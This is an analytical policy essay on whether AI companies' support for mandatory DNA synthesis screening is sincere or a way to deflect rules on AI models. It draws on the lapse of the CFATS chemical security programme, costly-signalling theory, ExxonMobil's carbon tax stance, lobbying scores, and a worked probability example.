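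David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford, disagreed with the materials-first conclusion. He said that since screening may sometimes fail, there must be other points of control, and "that's where the AI companies are going to have to step up". The remark appears to come from an interview in a June 2026 *Wired* report. WinBuzzer, which took it from another website, includes little of the surrounding discussion, so it is unclear whether Relman wanted legal duties on AI companies or better voluntary safeguards.

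His argument shows that screening needs a backup, but the backup could be somewhere other than AI companies. Sentinel Bio, for example, wants more checkpoints in the physical supply chain, such as at contract laboratories. Extra physical checks would cover people who use open models or no model, which a duty on developers of closed models would not. However, a person may question a chatbot for weeks before ordering anything, and AI companies can see those conversations while suppliers cannot.

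Several supporters of the June letter hold a view close to Relman's. Wormuth wrote that screening should not be the only guardrail, and suggested adding managed access, which limits who can use the riskiest tools or data. Geoff Ralston has argued that models should make dangerous requests hard to carry out. Neither was calling for a particular model rule, but their statements make it hard to present the letter as an agreement that screening is enough.

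Timing further weakens the case for the proposed division of labour. Congress has not passed the Senate bill, and the November policy takes effect only in stages, so for now the calculation with many unscreened suppliers is closer to reality than the one with few. Relaxing model rules now would remove one safeguard before the other is known to work. If legislators mean to trade model rules for screening, they would do better to get screening working first, test it with audits that resemble real purchases, and then decide how much regulation of models they can do without.

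### A chemical programme that lapsed

DNA screening would do nothing to prevent chemical weapons, but legislators usually write model rules to cover chemical and biological weapons together. Anyone who wants to replace those rules with controls on materials would also need controls on chemicals, which the United States partly had until 2023.

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, applied to sites that held large enough quantities of any of more than 300 listed chemicals, including chemical warfare agents and the substances used to make them. The government judged about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities to be high-risk. Those facilities had to write security plans that met 18 standards, accept inspections, and check staff and unescorted visitors for links to terrorism. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's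 audit office, describes the programme and what followed.

CFATS mainly secured places where chemicals were already stored, rather than checking each purchase. It is still a fair test of the wider principle, because it was meant partly to prevent theft and diversion, and an attacker who can steal a chemical does not have to buy it.

The legal authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but the Senate never considered the House bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). One senator, Rand Paul of Kentucky, blocked it. He objected that the rules duplicated other agencies' work and favoured big businesses that could afford compliance officers, as Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’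 expiry means rules will not be enforced* reported. Opponents of DNA screening mandates and of AI model rules have also complained that such rules favour big businesses that can afford compliance officers.

The companies that had to follow the rules wanted to keep them. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* quotes the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, urging Congress to reinstate the programme immediately. The council cited a government estimate that facilities had increased their security measures by almost 60 percent. The estimate does not show how many thefts or attacks those measures prevented.

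Three years later the programme had not returned. GAO found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran it, could no longer require inspections or collect the information it needed to identify high-risk sites. Owners now decide how much security they need. CISA offers voluntary help, but it has cut back most on-site assessments, and its staff working directly on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years.

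Chemical companies and officials told GAO that the worst loss was vetting against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot search themselves. The programme had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list. The vetting cost CISA about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or some $300,000 per match, excluding the companies' own costs. Being on the watchlist does not prove that someone was planning an attack. The checks may also have deterred others from applying. GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary vetting, but the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

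The lapse shows that a control on materials can disappear even when the regulated industry and nearly the whole House support it, although the Chemical Weapons Convention and other laws still apply to chemical weapons. A screening mandate that has an expiry date or needs regular funding could also lapse, and any model rule that Congress had given up in exchange would not automatically come back.

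It is unclear whether any AI company, investor or open-source advocate that favours controls on materials over model rules has asked Congress to restore CFATS. The signatories of the June letter asked only for controls on synthetic DNA and RNA and the equipment that makes them, and a16z's federal roadmap does not mention chemical precursors. Unless Congress restores the programme or somebody proposes a replacement, the case for lighter model rules is much weaker for chemical weapons than for biological ones.

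## How to judge whether the position is sincere

An executive who signs a letter on DNA screening may be worried about pandemics, regulation of AI models, or both, and the signature does not show which. Asking the executive does not help much, because someone trying to deflect regulation would also have reason to talk about pandemics. A company's motives are even harder to judge, because the scientists who test its models for biological risks and its lobbyists may want different things. Judging sincerity therefore requires comparing an actor's conduct with what a sincere actor and an insincere one would each be likely to do.

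In this section, an actor is sincere if it would still want a screening mandate that had no effect on the rules for AI models. A sincere actor may also expect to profit from the mandate. An actor that would lose interest in such a mandate was using screening for another purpose.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs nothing to make, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an action that an insincere actor would find too expensive to imitate. For example, the maker of an unreliable washing machine would lose money on repairs if it offered a long warranty, so a buyer can learn more from a warranty than from an advertisement.

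An AI developer's praise for DNA screening is little evidence of sincerity, because DNA companies would do most of the work. Asking legislators for a rule that could delay the developer's own next model is stronger evidence. But expense alone doesn't show sincerity, since companies that want strict rules and companies that want none can both afford a large political donation.

Motives are often mixed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle recalled joining a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations and finding that some companies feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He compared them to the supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists backed these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers backed them because their legal competitors had to shut. Yandle noted in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that economists and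 legal scholars had since applied the theory to subjects including antitrust and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

In the screening debate, biosecurity institutes resemble the Baptists. DNA companies that already screen, and the vendors that sell them software, most resemble the bootleggers, since a mandate would bring them business. AI developers fit the theory less well. Bootleggers sell more whisky as soon as the Sunday law takes effect, but a screening mandate would lighten AI developers' regulatory burden only if it led legislators to regulate AI models less strictly. The strongest evidence of deflection would be a company citing DNA screening as a reason to reject a particular rule on models.

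The bootleggers' profits have no bearing on whether closing bars on Sunday was good policy. Similarly, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts industry influence as regulatory capture only if the result harms the public interest, so lobbying for a good screening law out of pure self-interest would not qualify. An insincere signature could even do some good. Josh Wentzel, who works for one of the June letter's organisers, told Fortune (2026) that the letter would show legislators that AI companies and DNA sellers were equally concerned, and it could have that effect whatever the signatories privately thought.

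### Backing a mild rule to avoid a strict one

A company can have good financial reasons to support regulation it does not believe in. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance of a strict rule that would cost it $100 million, so its expected cost is $50 million. If it backs a milder rule costing $20 million, and this satisfies enough legislators to cut the chance of the strict rule to 20 percent, its expected cost falls to $40 million, $10 million less than before.

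The company gains even more if the mild rule falls on another industry. It then pays almost nothing, and each percentage point off the chance of the strict rule is worth $1 million to it. Support for DNA screening therefore needs more checking when it comes from an AI developer than when it comes from a DNA company. A developer could also profit from deflection that only slightly changed legislators' minds.

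Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and fewer worried that large companies would seek harsh rules to keep out competitors. One described efforts to shift duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy the models. The materials-first position would shift duties further, out of the AI industry.

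These were opinions, and none of the experts worked for a company developing such models. Most of them did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, agrees with them on one point, arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that shut out competitors. If that is right, a company's motive is more likely to be avoiding rules than shutting out competitors.

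Accusations of regulatory capture can also be self-serving. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations, citing Marc Andreessen, Yann LeCun and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, among others. An investor who says large developers want regulation to crush start-ups has an interest in being believed.

### Six tests

The easiest check is whether the actor named a specific control on materials, such as sequence screening by every DNA seller. The answer is usually in policy papers, testimony and consultation filings. A general remark that risks are better handled "downstream" does not count, because it would not require anyone to do anything differently. Omitting a specific control is not always a sign of insincerity, since a company answering questions about model weights may think DNA is off topic, as Meta and Hugging Face may have done in their NTIA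 filings. A specific request may also be poor evidence of sincerity if the actor only signed text that a think tank wrote.

The actor should also have asked for the control to be binding. The text of the bill it endorsed is better evidence of this than its press release. Backing the reintroduced Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would not pass this test, because the bill's standards are voluntary. The House Science Committee passed that bill by voice vote in April 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress About AI*. A company that supports a mandate but resists the audits that Gammack wants deserves less credit than one that asks for them.

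Spending is harder to fake than a statement, so it matters whether the actor put money or lobbyists behind the control. Federal lobbying reports are the main record, but they may omit small campaigns. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) gives the current reporting thresholds as $16,000 a quarter for a company's own lobbying and $3,500 for an outside firm. Of the 836 companies in that study, 185 had never filed a report. Large AI developers spend far more than the thresholds, so this omission matters mostly for open-source groups and start-ups.

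Totals can mislead in the other direction. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), but the figure does not show how much of that work concerned weapons or which side the lobbyists took. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counts lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, so it would include someone seeking permits for a data centre as well as someone discussing biological attacks.

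Timing can show whether support for screening depends on a threat of regulation. A sincere actor should keep asking for screening when no rule on AI models is pending, which one can check by comparing the dates of its statements with the legislative calendar. However, legislators somewhere in the United States have been considering rules on AI models almost continuously since 2023, so AI companies have had few chances to show that their support continues without that threat. An actor may also go quiet for innocent reasons, such as a legislature being out of session.

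In 2024, when SB 1047 was close to passing, OpenAI opposed it without proposing DNA screening as an alternative. If OpenAI had already seen screening as a way to avoid rules on models, it would probably have proposed it then. The omission is evidence against deliberate deflection at the time, but also against a strong early belief in screening.

A sincere actor should take the same position with the public, regulators, investors and senators' staff. Researchers can partly check this by comparing consultation filings, testimony, transcripts of investor calls and letters from trade associations. A change in what the actor asks for is more revealing than a change in tone, which is weak evidence of bad faith. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), which analyses responses to a European consultation on AI, notes that officials are more likely to turn away smaller associations or send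 them to junior staff. Groups with little access may therefore express their concerns more forcefully in public, and well-connected groups may do the same when private meetings are not working.

The most demanding test is whether the actor accepted a binding duty on itself. The best evidence is support for a bill imposing such a duty while legislators can still amend or reject it. Voluntary promises are weaker evidence because the company can withdraw them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

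This test can be unfair to sincere supporters of the materials-first position, who will refuse rules on AI models if they believe those rules do more harm than good. It would be fairer to ask them whether they would accept some other duty, such as helping to pay for screening or warning DNA suppliers about suspicious users. The test can also be too generous, because a large developer may accept a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself.

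### ExxonMobil and the carbon tax

The oil company ExxonMobil supported a carbon tax, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. Its position shows that a public stance can pass these tests and still leave doubt about its sincerity. The policy was specific and would have been binding, and the company would have had to pay the tax.

In May 2021 reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative arm, posed as recruitment consultants and interviewed Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist in Washington, by video. Unearthed's *Inside Exxon's playbook* quotes him as saying that "nobody is going to propose a tax on all Americans". He said that "the cynical side of me" recognised this, but that the policy "gives us a talking point" when people asked what Exxon supported. He agreed when asked whether the calculation was that the tax would never happen, and called it an effective "advocacy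 tool" with members of Congress.

Britain's Channel 4 News broadcast the recording on June 30. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2021), Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, apologised and said that the comments "in no way represent the company’s position", including its commitment to carbon pricing. A spokesman told Unearthed that the people interviewed had not helped develop the company's policies. The company acknowledged that a tax lacked broad support and said it was openly discussing other options. According to OE Digital's *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy*, McCoy wrote that he was "deeply embarrassed".

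The recording is good evidence that one experienced lobbyist found the position useful and thought it unlikely to cost anything. It is weaker evidence of why Exxon adopted the position. McCoy thought he was talking to recruiters and may have wanted to sound shrewd, and Greenpeace campaigns against oil companies. In a July 2021 letter to McCoy, House Oversight Democrats (2021) said his remarks presented the policy as a mere publicity stunt, which goes somewhat beyond what he said. A company can sincerely support a carbon tax while doubting that it will pass and finding it useful as an answer to critics.

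Exxon's earlier record gives reason for doubt even without the recording. In January 2009 Rex Tillerson, then its chief executive, endorsed a carbon tax as an alternative to cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits. Unearthed describes the Obama administration's cap-and-trade plan as the stricter policy. By 2013 Congress had rejected cap and trade, and Tillerson said, "I would not support putting a carbon tax in place today". His reason was that technology and less intrusive policies still had a lot to offer, and he may have meant it. But the support appeared when Exxon faced the threat of a stricter rule and faded after the threat had gone, as one would expect if the aim was deflection. The change also contradicts McCoy's claim that Exxon had been saying the same thing for a decade.

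The case shows that the cost of signaling support for a policy depends on how likely the policy is to pass. If a tax would cost a company $1 billion but has a 1% chance of becoming law, supporting it has an expected cost of only $10 million.

AI companies that support DNA screening are in nearly the opposite position from Exxon. A screening mandate can pass, as it did in California, but its costs fall mainly on others. Supporting one therefore costs AI companies little, though for a different reason, and a better test of their sincerity is what they do for the mandate beyond endorsing it. No AI lobbyist is known to have spoken about DNA screening as McCoy did about the carbon tax, so Exxon's conduct is not evidence about the conduct of AI companies.

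### Scoring lobbying

Climate researchers have tried to rely less on lucky recordings for such judgments. InfluenceMap, a nonprofit think tank, has scored companies' climate lobbying since 2015, and by September 2024 it covered about 600 companies and 300 industry groups. Its *LobbyMap Methodology* describes how analysts collect company websites, executives' statements, consultation responses, investor transcripts, press reports and documents obtained through freedom of information requests. They score each piece of evidence from +2, for strong support of a policy or efforts to strengthen it, to −2, for opposition. Support with conditions that would weaken the policy scores −1.

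The analysts compare companies' positions with findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, or with official proposals from governments carrying out the Paris Agreement, rather than with their own opinion of good climate policy. They then combine the resulting scores into a figure from 0 to 100. Positions on particular policies count for more than general statements. Among the sources, consultation responses and executives' statements carry the most weight. If a source contains no evidence, the analysts shift its weight to the others, so silence does not affect the score.

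InfluenceMap also scores trade associations, and an association's score counts more towards a company's result if, for example, the company's executives sit on the association's board. This would reveal a company that supports a rule in public while its trade association opposes it. A separate measure, engagement intensity, records how active the company is, whichever side it takes. A company with very little activity gets no score for its own position.

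Engagement intensity would be especially useful for DNA screening. An AI developer that signed one letter on screening but lobbied all year on state AI laws would have a favourable position and very low intensity, which is a fairer description than "supporter" or "hypocrite". Other parts of InfluenceMap's method would transfer badly. It gives heavy weight to executives' statements, so it would overrate signatures on a letter. It also gives most of the weight to the last three years, so a score for Exxon in 2021 would have largely left out Tillerson's reversal. InfluenceMap cannot see private meetings, and it lists lobbying disclosures only as a source it may add.

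Studies of AI lobbying use some of the same elements, though it is unclear whether any took them from InfluenceMap. The Future of Life Institute has an outside panel grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators, including one on their engagement with safety regulation. It found that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation.

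The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so its grades don't reflect OpenAI's September request for federal rules. The institute also campaigns on AI risk. Its seven graders include Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a sponsor of SB 1047 and of California's screening law, and Stuart Russell, who supported SB 1047. They are informed judges of a company's stance on legislation, but they are not neutral about the legislation itself.

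*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) catalogues ways companies influence policy and the arguments used to justify them. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* lists lobbying, political donations and the hiring of former policymakers among these methods, and reports that the most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation or creates red tape. Such a catalogue helps readers recognise a tactic, but it cannot show how often companies support good rules.

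None of these studies has a benchmark as widely accepted as the climate panel's findings. An analyst could compare companies' statements on DNA screening with the Senate bill, whose requirements are clear enough to serve as a benchmark. For rules on AI models, choosing the benchmark would mean deciding much of the dispute in advance.

### A worked update

Signing a public letter is weak evidence of sincerity if many insincere companies would sign too. Suppose that, of 100 AI companies, 50 sincerely want DNA screening and 50 do not. If 80 percent of the sincere companies sign the letter, and 60 percent of the insincere ones sign because it is good publicity, the signatories are 40 sincere and 30 insincere companies. The chance that a signatory is sincere is then 40 in 70, or 57 percent, only slightly higher than the 50 percent at the start.

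If half of the sincere signatories but only a tenth of the insincere ones also support a costly rule on themselves, the supporters will include 20 sincere companies and three insincere ones. The chance that a supporter is sincere rises to 20 in 23, or 87 percent. Among the signatories that do not support the rule, 20 are sincere and 27 are not, so the chance that one of them is sincere falls to 43 percent.

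These percentages are invented, which is the main weakness of the calculation. If insincere companies are just as likely as sincere ones to sign the letter, a signature is no evidence of sincerity. If 30 percent of insincere signatories would back the costly rule, rather than 10 percent, the final probability of sincerity falls from 87 to 69 percent. With the original figures, an observer who initially thought only one company in five was sincere would end at about 63 percent.

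No one can measure the inputs, because there is no group of companies whose sincerity is already known. An observer can also unintentionally choose inputs that suit an existing opinion of the company. A company that expects regulation anyway, as OpenAI may have after its agents' attacks, might ask for it regardless of its beliefs, so 10 percent looks too low. Anthropic might also gain from supporting a rule it did not believe in, because its reputation for safety helps it attract customers and staff.

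The figure for sincere companies is also uncertain. If most of them believed that rules on AI models were harmful, perhaps only a tenth would back such a rule. A refusal would then be no evidence about whether a company's support for screening was sincere, and the estimate would stay at 57 percent whether or not the company backed the rule. The calculation is still useful because it lets two people who disagree about a company find the assumption they disagree on.

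### The tests applied

In the table below, "shown" means the actor, or the named part of it, did what the test requires, and "contradicted" means it took the opposite position. "No evidence" means the known record does not settle the matter, perhaps only because nobody has looked. For companies and investment firms, executives' personal signatures on the June letter do not count.

| | Closed-model developers | Meta | Open-weight advocates | Investors | Policy institutes |
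|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Named a specific materials control** | Shown for Anthropic and OpenAI | No evidence | Shown for individuals | No evidence | Shown |
| **Asked for it to be binding** | Shown for Anthropic and OpenAI | No evidence | Shown for individuals | No evidence | Shown |
| **Spent money or lobbying to get it adopted** | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Shown |
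| **Kept to it when no model rule was pending** | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Shown for Gronvall of Johns Hopkins |
| **Took the same position in every venue** | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| **Accepted a binding duty concerning misuse of its own models** | Shown for Anthropic and OpenAI | Contradicted in 2024 | Shown for Hugging Face, light duties only | Contradicted for a16z | No evidence |

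Anthropic and OpenAI get credit for supporting specific and binding controls because each endorsed California's screening law as a company, though OpenAI's endorsement is weaker because it came late. OpenAI also accepted a duty on itself only recently, having opposed SB 1047. Microsoft's research on screening software does not count as spending to get a mandate passed. It is unclear whether Google or Microsoft would accept a binding duty on its own models.

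Meta is marked "contradicted" because of its NTIA filing and its concerns about SB 1047, and a16z because it opposed that bill. The disclosures that a16z would now accept do not concern misuse. Neither mark proves insincerity, because neither organisation is known to have asked for controls on materials, either in statements or through political spending.

The signs of sincerity for individuals come from the three open-model signatories of the June letter. Hugging Face's own position on screening is unclear, and the disclosure duties it told NTIA it would accept were much lighter than those in SB 1047.

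The institutes do best partly because advocacy is their job. They employ people to write about screening, and two of the institutes organised the letter. Gronvall called for a mandate in 2021, before rules on AI models were a serious prospect. Rules on models would place little burden on the institutes, so they cannot easily show that they would accept burdens of their own. Their funding and their independence from AI companies are better guides to their motives.

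Lobbying is the easiest gap to fill. If sponsors reintroduce the screening bills in January 2027, a developer that lobbies for the bills can list them by number in its first-quarter report, due that April.
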